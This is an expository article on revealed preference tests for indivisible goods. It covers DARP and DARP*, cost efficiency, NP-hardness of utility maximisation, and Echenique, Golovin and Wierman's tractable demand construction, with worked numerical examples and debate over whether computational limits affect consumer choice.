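The proof that the axioms are sufficient reuses Afriat's construction with one change. In the original, each observation contributes a straight-line function of the bundle's cost, but in the version for DARP*, that function is flat over a range of costs. The range covers bundles that cost no more than the agent spent but would have left too little to buy a unit of the cheapest good. In the example, the agent spent 3 and the cheapest unit cost 2, so the range runs from just above 1 up to 3. Setting both utility numbers to 0 and both multipliers to 1 gives the following scores.

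| Bundle | Function from prices (3, 2) | Function from prices (2, 3) | U, the smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the flat range, the first function would equal −1 at (0, 1) and the second would equal −1 at (1, 0). The Afriat inequalities would then require each bundle to have lower utility than the other. The flat range removes this conflict without making the utility function flat over whole-unit bundles, because adding a unit to any bundle in the range raises its cost above what the agent spent, where the function is positive.

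The resulting utility function is also quasiconcave on whole-unit bundles, so a bundle that is an average of others is never worse than the worst of them. Purchases at fixed unit prices therefore cannot refute quasiconcavity on its own, even when goods are indivisible.

### What happens to the money the agent does not spend

In their basic form, DARP and DARP* assume that the agent's budget equals the cost of its purchase. This assumption is harder to defend when goods are sold only in whole units, because even an agent that always wants more may have money left over that it cannot spend.

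The result of the test can depend on how much money is left unspent. Suppose the agent in the example had 4 to spend on each occasion instead of 3 and made the same purchases, leaving 1 unspent each time, which is too little to buy another unit. At prices (3, 2) it could have bought (0, 2), so (1, 0) must be at least as good as (0, 2) and therefore better than (0, 1). At prices (2, 3) it could have bought (2, 0), so (0, 1) must be better than (1, 0). These two requirements contradict each other, so no monotone utility function fits the choices.

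Forges and Iehlé handle this by letting the analyst add a gap to each budget. For DARP* the gap is a fraction of the price of the cheapest unit, and for DARP it is a fraction of the cost of one unit of every good. Larger gaps make more bundles affordable and the test harder to pass. The example passes DARP* until the gap reaches half the price of the cheapest unit, which brings the budget to 4. Forges and Iehlé suggest raising the gaps step by step to see how much unspent income can be allowed for before the data fail the test. With the largest possible gaps, DARP is more demanding than GARP.

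People do not always spend their whole budget. *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets* (Cosaert and Demuynck, 2013) describes an experiment by Mattei in which 100 business students each completed 20 exercises, dividing a budget among eight goods. Although a computer warned them about their totals, 47 students spent less than 99 per cent of the budget and 6 spent less than 90 per cent.

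Polisson and Quah keep GARP and instead change the model of the agent. They suppose that the agent can spend leftover money on a divisible good outside the record, such as electricity. Paying 3 for a bundle when an equally good one costs 2 then wastes money that could have bought more electricity. A maximiser therefore chooses the cheapest of any equally good bundles, a property they call cost efficiency. Any cheaper bundle the agent passed over must then have strictly lower utility, an inference that can fail when all goods come in whole units, so the record satisfies GARP.

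The observer does not need to know the price of the divisible good or how much of it the agent bought. The agent must always want more of that good, and the agent's ranking of the recorded bundles must not depend on how much of it the agent has. The second assumption would be a poor one if the divisible good were petrol and the recorded goods were cars and bicycles. The ranking does not have to meet any other condition, not even monotonicity.

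Conversely, any whole-unit data that satisfy GARP could have come from an agent of this kind. The agent's overall utility can be Afriat's function of the recorded goods plus the quantity of the divisible good. This result assumes that the price of the divisible good can vary freely between observations. If the price must stay constant, the data must satisfy cyclical monotonicity, a stronger condition.

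Fujishige and Yang (2012) reach the same conclusion without a divisible good. Forges and Iehlé explain that Fujishige and Yang assume cost efficiency directly, so they need no account of where the savings go. The agent must still maximise utility as well as being cost efficient. Polisson and Quah give the example of an agent for whom (1, 0) and (0, 2) both have utility 3 and (0, 1) has utility 2. At prices (1, 1/2) the agent aims for utility 3 and buys (1, 0), and at prices (1, 1) it aims for utility 2 and buys (0, 1). It reaches each target as cheaply as possible, but its choices violate GARP because at the second prices it could have bought (1, 0) for the same money.

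The choice between these tests depends on whether the agent valued leftover money. A shopper can spend the change elsewhere, which favours GARP. In an experiment where unspent tokens become worthless, subjects have no reason to prefer the cheaper of two equally good bundles, so DARP* is the fairer test.

### Choosing from a list

Some agents choose from a list of bundles rather than from everything they can afford at given prices. An experimenter might offer a child four plates of snacks, or a buyer might pick a car from a catalogue. With a list, the observer knows exactly what was available and doesn't need an assumption about unspent money.

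Cosaert and Demuynck show that in this setting, assumptions about the utility function that add nothing when budgets are linear can fail, so the observer has to decide how much to assume. They separate four cases, depending on whether utility is weakly monotone or monotone, and whether it is also concave. If an agent picks (1, 1) from a list that also contains (1, 2), no monotone utility function can explain the choice, but a weakly monotone one equal to the number of complete pairs can.

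A monotone utility function can also explain choices that no monotone and concave function can. Suppose the agent picks (2, 0) when the alternative is (1, 2), and picks (0, 2) when the alternative is (1, 1). A monotone utility function that scores (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 0) at 1, 2, 3 and 4 explains both choices. Since (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), concavity requires its utility to be at least the average of theirs. But the choices imply that (0, 2) is at least as good as (1, 1), and that (2, 0) is at least as good as (1, 2), which is strictly better than (1, 1) by monotonicity. The average is therefore higher than the utility of (1, 1), which violates concavity.

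Linear prices could not have produced that second list. If (0, 2) exhausted the budget and (1, 1) was affordable, then good 1 cost no more than good 2, so the agent could have bought (2, 0) as well. Because a list can leave out such bundles, choices from lists can reveal failures of concavity that choices at linear prices would not.

For weakly monotone utility, the test again looks for cycles. A chosen bundle is revealed preferred to another if the list it was chosen from contained some bundle with at least as much of every good as that other bundle, and strictly preferred if the list contained some bundle with more of every good. When each list consists of all the whole-unit bundles within a budget, this test is the same as DARP, and its counterpart for monotone utility is the same as DARP*.

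Experimenters can also choose their lists so that ordinary GARP remains valid. Cosaert and Demuynck show that Harbaugh, Krause and Berry's experiment on children's choices meets the conditions for testing monotone utility. It does not meet the conditions for weakly monotone utility, so a child who valued goods only in fixed combinations could choose consistently and still violate GARP.

### Testing stays easy, but maximising may not

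When goods are indivisible and the analyst knows the prices, testing choices for consistency is as easy as it is with divisible goods, and only maximising the utility function that the analyst constructs is NP-hard.

Forges and Iehlé note that testing DARP takes no more computation than testing GARP. The graph has the same arrows, and an arrow is strict if the agent could have afforded the other bundle plus the extra units. The method based on strongly connected components therefore still works, in about n² steps for n observations. It never lists the affordable bundles, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of goods. When the experimenter supplies the lists directly, the weakly monotone test compares each chosen bundle with every bundle on every list, which also takes polynomial time.

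Now suppose the analyst wants to predict a purchase at new prices from a single observation. Afriat's utility function then has only one piece and is linear, so it ranks bundles by what they would have cost at the observed prices. The analyst has to find which of the bundles the agent can afford at the new prices would have cost the most at the observed prices. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag with items of different weights and values wants the most valuable load within a weight limit. Here the new prices are the weights, the observed prices are the values, and income is the limit.

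Suppose the old prices were (10, 7), the new prices are (6, 5) and income is 10. If the goods were divisible, the agent would spend everything on good 1, which yields 10/6 units of utility per unit of money, compared with 7/5 for good 2. If the agent followed the same rule but could buy only whole units, it would buy one unit of good 1, for a utility of 10, and leave 4 unspent. Two units of good 2 would use the whole budget and give a utility of 14. Comparing utility per unit of money is therefore not enough to find the best bundle, because the answer also depends on which combinations of whole units fit within the budget.

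This fitting problem is NP-hard when there are many goods. In the exact-bill puzzle, with its five items and a bill of 31, the shop had only one of each item. An agent in this model can buy several units of the same good, so the puzzle does not carry over directly. But if each item is represented by two goods, one for taking it and one for leaving it, suitable prices can force the agent to treat each item as if there were only one.

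| Original price | Price of the "take" good | Price of the "leave" good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 101,004 | 101,000 |
| 7 | 102,007 | 102,000 |
| 12 | 104,012 | 104,000 |
| 15 | 108,015 | 108,000 |
| 21 | 116,021 | 116,000 |

The first digit of each price counts the units bought, the next two digits are a label, and the last three hold the original price or zero. Suppose the agent spends exactly 531,031. It must buy five units, because four cost too little and six cost too much. The five labels must add up to 31, and five numbers drawn from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 do so only if each appears once, so the agent buys exactly one good from each row. The last three digits then add up to 31 only if the items taken solve the original puzzle. Taking the items priced at 4, 12 and 15 and leaving the other two solves it, and the five goods cost 531,031.

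The puzzle becomes a prediction problem when an analyst has seen the agent buy a single bundle at these ten prices and wants to know what it would buy at the same prices with an income of 531,031. Under Afriat's utility function, the best bundle is the most expensive one within that budget, and it costs exactly 531,031 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The same construction works for any number of items, and the prices stay short enough to write down quickly. A polynomial-time method for maximising Afriat's function over whole-unit bundles would therefore solve every exact-bill puzzle in polynomial time.

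Adding a divisible good that the data don't record makes GARP the right test but doesn't remove the difficulty. In the utility function that Polisson and Quah construct, if the divisible good is expensive enough, the agent wants to spend as much as possible on the whole-unit goods. The agent then faces the same problem of finding whole units whose prices add up to an exact total.

The result requires the number of goods to grow. For any fixed number of goods, maximising Afriat's function is a linear program in which a fixed number of variables must be whole numbers. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that such problems can be solved in polynomial time, though the running time grows steeply as goods are added. With a single observation, the problem is also manageable for many goods if prices and income are small whole numbers. A computer can fill in a table of the best utility for an income of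 1, then 2, and so on, making one comparison per good for each entry. An income of 10,000 pence and 100 goods require about a million comparisons. This method is less useful with many observations, because the table has to track the bundle's cost at every observed price vector.

The hardness, then, lies in maximising one particular function that fits the data. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, show that a different construction avoids this difficulty.

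### Supermodular and submodular utility

Choosing a utility function with more structure might make maximisation easier. Two well-studied properties describe how goods combine. The join of bundles x and y contains the larger of their two quantities of each good, and the meet contains the smaller. For example, the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1), and their meet is (0, 0).

A utility function is supermodular if, for every pair of bundles, the sum of the utilities of their join and meet is at least the sum of the utilities of the two bundles. It is submodular if, for every pair, the first sum is at most the second. Under a supermodular function, an extra unit of coffee adds at least as much utility when the agent has more sugar, so economists have used supermodularity to describe goods that go well together. Under a submodular function, the extra unit adds at most as much utility when the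 agent has more sugar.

Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, prove that if choices over a finite set of bundles have a monotone rationalisation, they also have a supermodular one. The set must contain the join and meet of any two of its members. For example, the set of all bundles with at most ten units of each good meets this condition. The result also covers nonlinear budgets.

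A monotone utility function can be made supermodular without changing the choices it explains. We can rank the bundles from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and replace the utility at each rank with a score that doubles from one rank to the next: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This preserves the order of the bundles, so the new function explains the same choices. If neither of two bundles contains the other, their join contains more than either and so ranks above both. Its score is therefore at least twice the higher of their scores, which is at least their sum. If one bundle contains the other, the join and meet are the same two bundles, so the sums are equal.

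A similar argument gives a submodular function if each step up in rank adds half as much as the step before, rather than twice as much. For the four bundles (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with utility equal to the number of units, the supermodular scores are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the submodular scores are 0, 2, 2 and 3. An agent with either function makes the same choices, so we cannot tell from those choices whether the goods are complements in this sense.

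The argument requires utility to be monotone, not just weakly monotone. Suppose an agent thinks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally good, and all better than (0, 0). No supermodular function represents this preference, because the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (1, 1), is no better than either bundle, and their meet, (0, 0), is worse.

Combining supermodularity with concavity does restrict choices, even though neither does on its own. Chambers and Echenique give an example, shown here with quantities doubled to keep them whole. At prices (2, 1.1) the agent buys (2, 4) for 8.4, and at prices (2.1, 1) it buys (4, 2) for 10.4. These purchases satisfy GARP. On the first occasion (3, 2) would have cost 8.2, so in a monotone rationalisation over divisible bundles U(2, 4) > U(3, 2). On the second, (3, 4) would have cost 10.3, so U(4, 2) > U(3, 4). But concavity implies that the third unit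 of good 1 adds at least as much as the fourth when the agent has four units of good 2:

U(3, 4) − U(2, 4) ≥ U(4, 4) − U(3, 4).

Supermodularity implies that the two extra units of good 2 add at least as much when the agent has four units of good 1 as when it has three:

U(4, 4) − U(4, 2) ≥ U(3, 4) − U(3, 2).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives U(3, 4) − U(4, 2) ≥ U(2, 4) − U(3, 2). The right-hand side is positive, so U(3, 4) > U(4, 2), which contradicts the second purchase.

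Finding the best bundle within a budget can be hard even when the utility function is both supermodular and submodular. Linear functions have both properties, because the join and meet of two bundles together contain exactly the same goods as the two bundles. Afriat's function for a single observation is linear, and maximising it within a budget is already NP-hard.

Polynomial-time algorithms can maximise supermodular functions when every combination of items is allowed. For a monotone utility function this is trivial, since the answer is to take everything. The algorithms rely on being able to combine two good selections into one. A budget prevents this, because an agent may be able to afford (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately but not (1, 1).

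Submodular functions have approximation algorithms instead. When utility is monotone, each item is available once and the empty bundle scores zero, these algorithms find an affordable selection with at least about 63 per cent of the highest attainable utility. But choices reveal only the order of the scores, so the percentage depends on which scores the analyst picked. Suppose the agent can afford both goods. With the submodular scores above, (1, 0) has two thirds of the utility of (1, 1) and meets the guarantee. If utility is the number of units, (1, 0) has only half and does not meet the guarantee.

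## Constructing a demand function instead of a utility function

To predict purchases of whole-unit goods, an analyst needs a rule that assigns a bundle to every budget. Choosing a utility function and then maximising it can lead to NP-hard problems, even if the function is as simple as Afriat's. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman instead extend the observed choices directly to a demand function that a computer can evaluate quickly, and then show that some utility function would produce the same demand.

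### The theorem

Echenique (2013), in *Complexity*, states that, for indivisible goods with positive prices, a data set is rationalisable if and only if a tractable monotone utility function rationalises it. Rationalisation here is strict, so each purchase must be the only best bundle in its budget set. A utility function is tractable if an algorithm can find the best affordable bundle in polynomial time for every budget.

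One direction is immediate, since data that a tractable monotone utility function rationalises are rationalisable. The other direction is surprising. If the agent's actual utility function strictly rationalises the data, so does another function that is monotone and easy to maximise, even when the actual one is not monotone and is extremely hard to maximise.

*A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* proves this with a stronger standard than polynomial time. The utility function can be maximised in strongly polynomial time, which means that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of goods and observations but not on the size of the prices and incomes. The table-filling method for the knapsack problem does not meet this standard, because it takes a hundred times as long if the analyst converts pounds to pence.

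### The rule

If some utility function strictly rationalises the data, the data satisfy SARP, because utility falls at every step along a chain of revealed preferences among distinct bundles. The analyst can then build the demand function in three steps.

1. List the observed bundles from best to worst, so that each bundle comes before every other observed bundle that the agent could have afforded when buying it.
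2. Given a new budget, go down the list and stop at the first bundle the agent can afford.
3. Spend what is left on extra units in a fixed order: as many units of good 1 as possible, then as many of good 2, and so on.

If the agent can afford none of the observed bundles, step 3 starts from the empty bundle.

The list in step 1 always exists when there are no cycles. At least one bundle has no other revealed preferred to it, so the analyst can put that bundle at the top, remove it and repeat. The search that Talla Nobibon and colleagues use to test the axioms also orders the observations, so an analyst who has already run it only needs to reverse that order to get the list.

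For the three purchases used to illustrate Afriat's theorem, the list is A (3, 3), B (4, 1), C (1, 2). At prices (3, 2) and income 10, the agent can't afford A, which costs 15, or B, which costs 14. C costs 7, which leaves 3, enough for one more unit of good 1, so the rule gives (2, 2). The next table shows the rule's results for other incomes at the same prices.

| Income | Best affordable observed bundle | Money left | Bundle chosen |
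|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | 6 | (2, 0) |
| 7 | C: (1, 2) | 0 | (1, 2) |
| 10 | C: (1, 2) | 3 | (2, 2) |
| 13 | C: (1, 2) | 6 | (3, 2) |
| 14 | B: (4, 1) | 0 | (4, 1) |
| 15 | A: (3, 3) | 0 | (3, 3) |

Afriat's function U(x) = min{x₁ + x₂ − 6, x₁ + 2x₂ − 7, 2x₁ + x₂ − 7} fits the same three purchases but does not determine a single bundle at prices (3, 2) and income 10. If goods are bought in whole units, three bundles reach the highest attainable utility of −2: (0, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 2). An analyst would need another rule to choose among them.

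### Why the rule maximises a monotone utility

The rule chooses the bundles that are best under the following preference. One bundle contains another if it has at least as much of every good. To compare two bundles, we find the highest-listed observed bundle that each one contains. Whichever contains the higher-listed one is better. If the highest-listed one is the same for both, or neither contains any, we compare them lexicographically: the bundle with more of good 1 is better, and if they have equal amounts of good 1, the bundle with more of good 2 is better, and so on.

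For any budget, z denotes the highest-listed observed bundle the agent can afford. The agent cannot afford any observed bundle listed above z, so it cannot afford a bundle that contains one, which would cost at least as much. The best affordable bundles are therefore among those that contain z. Of these, the lexicographically largest has as much of good 1 as the budget allows after paying for z, then as much of good 2 as the remaining money allows, and so on. This is the bundle step 3 produces. If the agent can afford no observed bundle, the same argument applies with the empty bundle as z.

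The preference is monotone. If x has more of some good than y and no less of any other, x contains every observed bundle that y contains, so it ranks at least as high in the comparison of observed bundles. If they tie, x ranks higher in the lexicographic comparison because it has more of the first good in which they differ.

The preference also reproduces the data. At the prices of an observed purchase, with income equal to what the agent spent, every other observed bundle the agent could have afforded comes later in the list, so step 2 stops at the bundle the agent bought. No money is left for step 3, so the rule returns that bundle. It is the unique best choice because the preference never ties two different bundles.

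The proof did not have to assume monotonicity at the start because it treated the cost of the purchase as the budget. If the analyst instead observes income, and the agent left enough unspent to buy another unit, no monotone utility function can explain the choice. If the agent always left too little for another unit, the proof still works once the list accounts for everything the agent could have afforded with its full income.

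Because the goods come in whole units, there is also a formula for a utility function that represents this preference. In the example, let L(x) be 3 if x contains A. If it does not, let L(x) be 2 if x contains B, 1 if it contains C but not B, and 0 if it contains none of them. Then define

s(x) = x₁ + x₂/(1 + x₂) and V(x) = L(x) + s(x)/(1 + s(x)).

The fraction x₂/(1 + x₂) rises with x₂ but never reaches 1, so no quantity of good 2 can outweigh a unit of good 1. Likewise, s(x)/(1 + s(x)) never reaches 1, so no quantity of either good can outweigh a higher value of L. The three bundles that tied under Afriat's function now have different utilities.

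| Bundle | L | s | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5/6 | 5/11 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 7/4 | 1 + 7/11 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 8/3 | 1 + 8/11 |

With more goods, the analyst can nest further fractions of the same kind. With divisible goods, no formula can represent a lexicographic preference. Each quantity of good 1 would need its own interval of utilities to rank the different quantities of good 2, and these intervals could not overlap. A divisible good has uncountably many possible quantities, but the number line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

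### Choices that involve ties

The theorem requires strict rationalisation, so it does not cover an agent that chooses between equally good bundles. For example, the earlier agent that bought (1, 0) at prices (3, 2) and (0, 1) at prices (2, 3) violates SARP even though it maximises a monotone utility.

A small change to the construction covers these cases too. DARP*, Forges and Iehlé's test for monotone utility over whole units, allows a cycle of revealed preferences if at no step could the agent have afforded the next bundle plus an extra unit. The analyst can give all the bundles in such a cycle the same place in the list, treating them as equally good. A bundle that contains one of them plus at least one extra unit ranks above them all, and lexicographic order breaks ties between such bundles when they share a place in the list.

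To choose from a new budget, the analyst finds the highest place with an affordable bundle and adds units in the fixed order to each affordable bundle in that place. The best bundle is the lexicographically largest result that includes at least one extra unit. If the agent cannot afford to add a unit to any affordable bundle in that place, they are all equally good. This takes only a little more work than the original rule.

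The modified preference still explains the data. When the agent bought a bundle that shares its place with others, DARP* implies that it could not have afforded any of those others plus an extra unit. So the only affordable bundles as good as its purchase were others from the same place. In the two-purchase example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a place, and the agent could not have afforded anything better on either occasion.

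### The proof through SARP

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman prove their theorem by treating the rule as a complete demand function and showing that it satisfies SARP. Any demand function that satisfies SARP maximises some preference, so they can show that the choices are rational without writing the preference down.

Echenique explains the argument using two choices. Suppose the rule chose x from one budget and a different bundle y from another, and both bundles were affordable in both budgets. There are two possibilities, depending on where the rule started.

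If the rule built x and y from different observed bundles, one of those bundles comes earlier in the list. Suppose the rule built x from the earlier one. The agent could afford x in the budget where the rule chose y, so it could also have afforded the observed bundle that x contains. The rule would then have stopped at that bundle or an earlier one, before reaching the bundle from which it built y.

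If the rule started from the same observed bundle both times, x and y both contain that bundle, and the agent could afford both in either budget. The rule picks the lexicographically largest affordable bundle that contains the starting one, so x would have to be larger than y in the first budget and smaller in the second. This is a contradiction, so neither case is possible.

The argument extends to longer cycles. Along a chain of revealed preferences, the starting bundle can stay the same or move down the list, but not up, so in a cycle it must stay the same. Each choice would then have to be lexicographically larger than the next, which is impossible in a cycle.

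The two proofs use the same comparisons, but the direct one also identifies the preference, so we can see that the preference is monotone. The proof through SARP shows the condition that any other method of extending the data would have to satisfy. An analyst who replaced step 3 with a different spending rule would need to check that the new demand function contained no cycles. For example, a rule that spent leftover money on whichever good was most expensive at the time might produce choices that no single preference could explain.

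For example, suppose the agent can afford no observed bundle, and the analyst's rule is to spend as much as possible on the more expensive good. With income 4, this rule chooses (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle would have cost only 2 at the other's prices, so these choices contradict each other. The fixed order in step 3 prevents this because the priority of the goods never depends on their prices.

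A preference that fits the observed choices also determines what the agent would choose from budgets nobody has observed. In *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) show that this step can fail for theories in which agents do not simply choose the best option. An explanation may fit every observed choice but have no extension to unobserved problems that still obeys the theory, so a test that checks only the observed problems can mislead the analyst.

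### How the rule avoids the hard problem

The earlier exact-bill puzzle with ten goods shows what happened to the difficulty. Finding the best bundle under Afriat's function meant deciding whether some combination cost exactly 531,031. Suppose the only recorded purchase is one unit of the good priced at 101,004, and this good comes first in the fixed order.

The rule begins with the recorded unit, which leaves 430,027. It then adds four units of the same good for 404,016. The remaining 26,011 is too little to buy any other good, so the rule stops with five units. This procedure does not require determining whether the puzzle has a solution.

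Both utility functions strictly rationalise the recorded purchase. Under Afriat's function, a more expensive bundle is always better at these prices, so the agent wants to spend all its money. An agent with the preference behind the rule wants more of the first good, even if this leaves money it cannot spend. This second agent chooses the quantity of each good before considering the next, so it never has to search through combinations.

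The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, which concerns finding the best bundle under a utility function that someone has specified. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a letter by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman about their theorem, points out that consumer theory requires only that some utility function explain the agent's behaviour. The analyst can choose a convenient one. *Tractable Choice* (2023) cites their work to illustrate how carefully researchers have to translate results from computer science into statements about economics.

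### Time and memory

Once the analyst has the list, answering a new query takes little computation. Finding the cost of an observed bundle takes one multiplication per good, and spending what is left takes at most one division per good, with the result rounded down to a whole number. With 10,000 observations and 100 goods, a query needs at most about a million multiplications and a hundred divisions. Preparing the list takes longer, since it may require comparing every pair of observations, but the analyst only has to do it once.

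The number of steps per query grows in proportion to the number of observations, n. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman prove that no method that starts from the raw data can avoid this in the worst case, even with two goods. Their bound applies to a standard model of a computer that can process about log n bits in one step.

For example, suppose we ask what the agent would buy at prices (1, 1) with an income of 2. In all but one observation, the agent buys (1, 0) at prices (1, 1), which gives no information about how it would spend 2. In the remaining observation, it buys either (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) at the same prices. Any of these purchases is consistent with the other observations, and the demand function has to return whichever one the agent made. An algorithm that doesn't know where this observation is may have to read the whole record to find it.

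This bound includes the time to read the data, but an analyst with many queries can organise the record beforehand. For two goods, a computer can divide the ordered list into halves, quarters and so on, and store the outer boundary of the bundles in each part. It can then find the cheapest bundle in any part by a quick search along that part's boundary, and use this to locate the first affordable bundle without checking the whole list. The number of steps per query then grows with the square of log n.

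Echenique, Golovin and Wierman prove that storing a demand function that rationalises n observations takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of n log n bits, even with two goods. This limit on compression applies however the demand function is constructed, including by maximising a utility function.

Counting the possible records shows why. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases at prices (1, 1), with incomes of 1,000, 1,001, and so on up to 1,999, and always spends everything. At an income of 1,000 it can choose any of 1,001 bundles, from (0, 1,000) to (1,000, 0), and at higher incomes it has more options. Every combination of choices is consistent, because a purchase made with a larger income is revealed preferred to those made with smaller incomes, but never the reverse, so there can be no cycle.

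There are therefore more than 1,000^1,000 possible records. Any two differ in what the agent bought from at least one budget, so no demand function can fit both. Identifying one record among this many takes about 10,000 bits.

The rule comes fairly close to this minimum. Once the observed bundles are in order, it no longer needs the old prices. Each quantity in this example is below 2,000 and fits in 11 bits, so two quantities for each of 1,000 bundles take 22,000 bits.

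### What the demand function does not reveal

The preference behind the rule describes most shoppers poorly. Once the agent can afford A, it spends as much of any extra money as possible on good 1. It would rather have (4, 3) than (3, 1,000), because both contain A and the first has one more unit of good 1. If the goods were coffee and bread, the agent would give up 997 loaves for a fourth unit of coffee.

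Its choices can also change abruptly with income. At prices (3, 2), raising income from 6 to 7 switches its choice from (2, 0) to (1, 2), because C becomes affordable. These jumps occur at the observed bundles, which depend on the budgets the observer happened to record.

The preference need not be quasiconcave either. In the example, (3, 1) lies halfway between (1, 2) and (5, 0) but is worse than both. It is worse than (1, 2) because (1, 2) is an observed bundle and (3, 1) contains none. It is worse than (5, 0), which also contains none, because it has less of good 1. The utility function that Forges and Iehlé construct is quasiconcave, but an analyst who wants to use it for predictions needs another way around the difficulty of maximising it.

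The analyst also makes arbitrary decisions that affect the predictions. One is to buy good 1 before good 2 in step 3. The observations give no reason to prefer this order, since the reverse order would also reproduce all three purchases. But at prices (3, 2) and income 10, reversing the order would change the predicted choice from (2, 2) to (1, 3).

The order of the observed bundles is sometimes arbitrary too. In the earlier consistent record, the agent bought (1, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), and each time could not have afforded the other bundle. The analyst may therefore list either one first. At prices (1, 1) and income 5, both bundles cost 5, so the rule predicts whichever one the analyst listed first.

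The three purchases A, B and C do not rule out any choice a monotone agent could make at prices (3, 2) and income 10. Such an agent will not leave enough money to buy another unit, so it must choose (0, 5), (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 0). C is affordable in this budget, so the agent must prefer its new choice to C. But none of the four bundles was affordable when it bought C, since they would have cost 5, 5, 6 and 6 and it spent only 4. It also cannot afford A or B in the new budget, so choosing any of the four creates no cycle.

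The analyst could add the purchase of any one of these bundles to the record and apply the construction again to get a tractable monotone utility function that predicts that purchase. The three observations therefore give no reason to expect (2, 2) over the other three bundles.

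## Whether limits on computation show up in choices

If some utility function strictly rationalises a finite record of purchases, then by the tractability theorem so does one that is easy to maximise. *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* concludes that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences whatsoever" for consumer theory. Other economists take the hardness results as evidence that real consumers cannot behave as the theory says.

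### Problems too hard for a shopper

*The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) gives the example of John, who spends a little over $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but thinks he can't afford $99 a month for a car. His friend Mary points out that giving up the coffee and newspaper would pay for one, and he buys the car. John already knew all the prices but had never considered that bundle. A utility maximiser would not change its purchases on being told about a bundle it could already afford.

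John was not simply careless, they argue, because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Suppose a consumer wants to make calls, read email and play music. A phone handles calls and email, a tablet handles email and music, and a music player handles only music. Let the consumer's utility be

phones × (phones + tablets) × (tablets + players).

Utility is at least 1 if the consumer's purchases cover all three functions, and 0 if they leave one out. With many products and functions, each product priced at 1, and an income of 10, reaching a utility of 1 means finding ten products that together cover every function, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. The utility function is still an ordinary one, since it is continuous and quasiconcave and never falls when a quantity rises.

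In the proof, the utility function can vary from one problem to the next, but a real consumer has only one function, which might be easy to maximise. Gilboa and colleagues reply that every new product changes the function, so the consumer faces new problems.

They also expect households to copy one another, because a good bundle is hard to find but easy to evaluate once seen. A household copying for this reason needs to see only one neighbour with the bundle, whereas one copying out of conformity should respond to how many neighbours have it. Households may also split their income into budgets for food, transport and so on, and then refuse to buy an item that they would buy as a birthday present.

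### What the as-if reply leaves open

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman had answered arguments of this kind ten years earlier. They argued that consumer theory requires only that people act as if they maximise some utility function, so the difficulty of maximising a particular one is not evidence against the theory. Gilboa and colleagues accept this as-if reading but doubt that people choose consistently when their budgets are large. A graduate student living on $25,000 a year can compare the few bundles she can afford. Once she is a well-paid professor, she can afford more bundles than she can imagine, and her choices may no longer satisfy the axioms.

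The theorem does not address this doubt, because it applies only to records that some utility function strictly rationalises. If the coffee and the car cost exactly the same, John bought two different bundles from the same budget. His purchases then violate SARP, so the theorem does not apply. They still satisfy GARP, so an analyst who allows ties would wrongly conclude that John was indifferent.

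The reply also depends on the record being finite, because the analyst may choose a new utility function whenever the record grows. Suppose an agent somehow always finds the best bundle under a linear utility function, however many goods there are, and breaks ties in a fixed order. After 100 purchases, the analyst can fit them with a demand function that works down a list of the observed bundles. If it mispredicts the next purchase, the analyst can add that purchase to the list, and the function fits again. Each of these demand functions is easy to compute, but no easily computed function fits every choice the agent could make. Any utility function that strictly rationalises all those choices has the same best bundles as the original, so finding them is just as hard.

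*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) makes a similar point about memory. An algorithm can store the right answers to any finite set of choice problems and behave differently on all others. Tractability alone therefore restricts only how choices vary across an unlimited collection of problems. An earlier version, *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020), called tractability "toothless" in consumer theory, arguing that every rationalisable choice rule there is tractable. That claim goes further than the theorem, which covers finite records and not whole rules.

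### Requiring the whole rule to be tractable

Camara's agent makes many decisions whose results are uncertain. An outcome is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the income from each of n assets, and the agent chooses between lotteries over outcomes. Camara calls the agent rational if it maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function. The agent must be able to choose between any two lotteries and from product menus, in which each asset has its own short list of options and every combination is allowed, so no budget constraint makes the choice difficult.

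The agent's choice rule is tractable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry it out in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. A product menu's description lists each decision's options separately, so it stays short even though the number of combinations grows exponentially.

Camara first assumes symmetry, so that the agent does not care which asset the income comes from. If P ≠ NP, a rational and symmetric agent is then tractable exactly when its utility function has the form

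u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so this agent can make each decision without looking at the others. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and experiments have found people doing it. For an investor who cares only about total income, the formula implies indifference to risk.

To see why other utility functions are hard, suppose an investor needs an income of 1 and has no use for more, so utility is the smaller of total income and 1. There are three equally likely states of the world and three decisions.

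| Decision | Option A pays 1 in | Option B pays 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 1 | State 2 |
| 2 | State 1 | State 3 |
| 3 | State 2 | State 3 |

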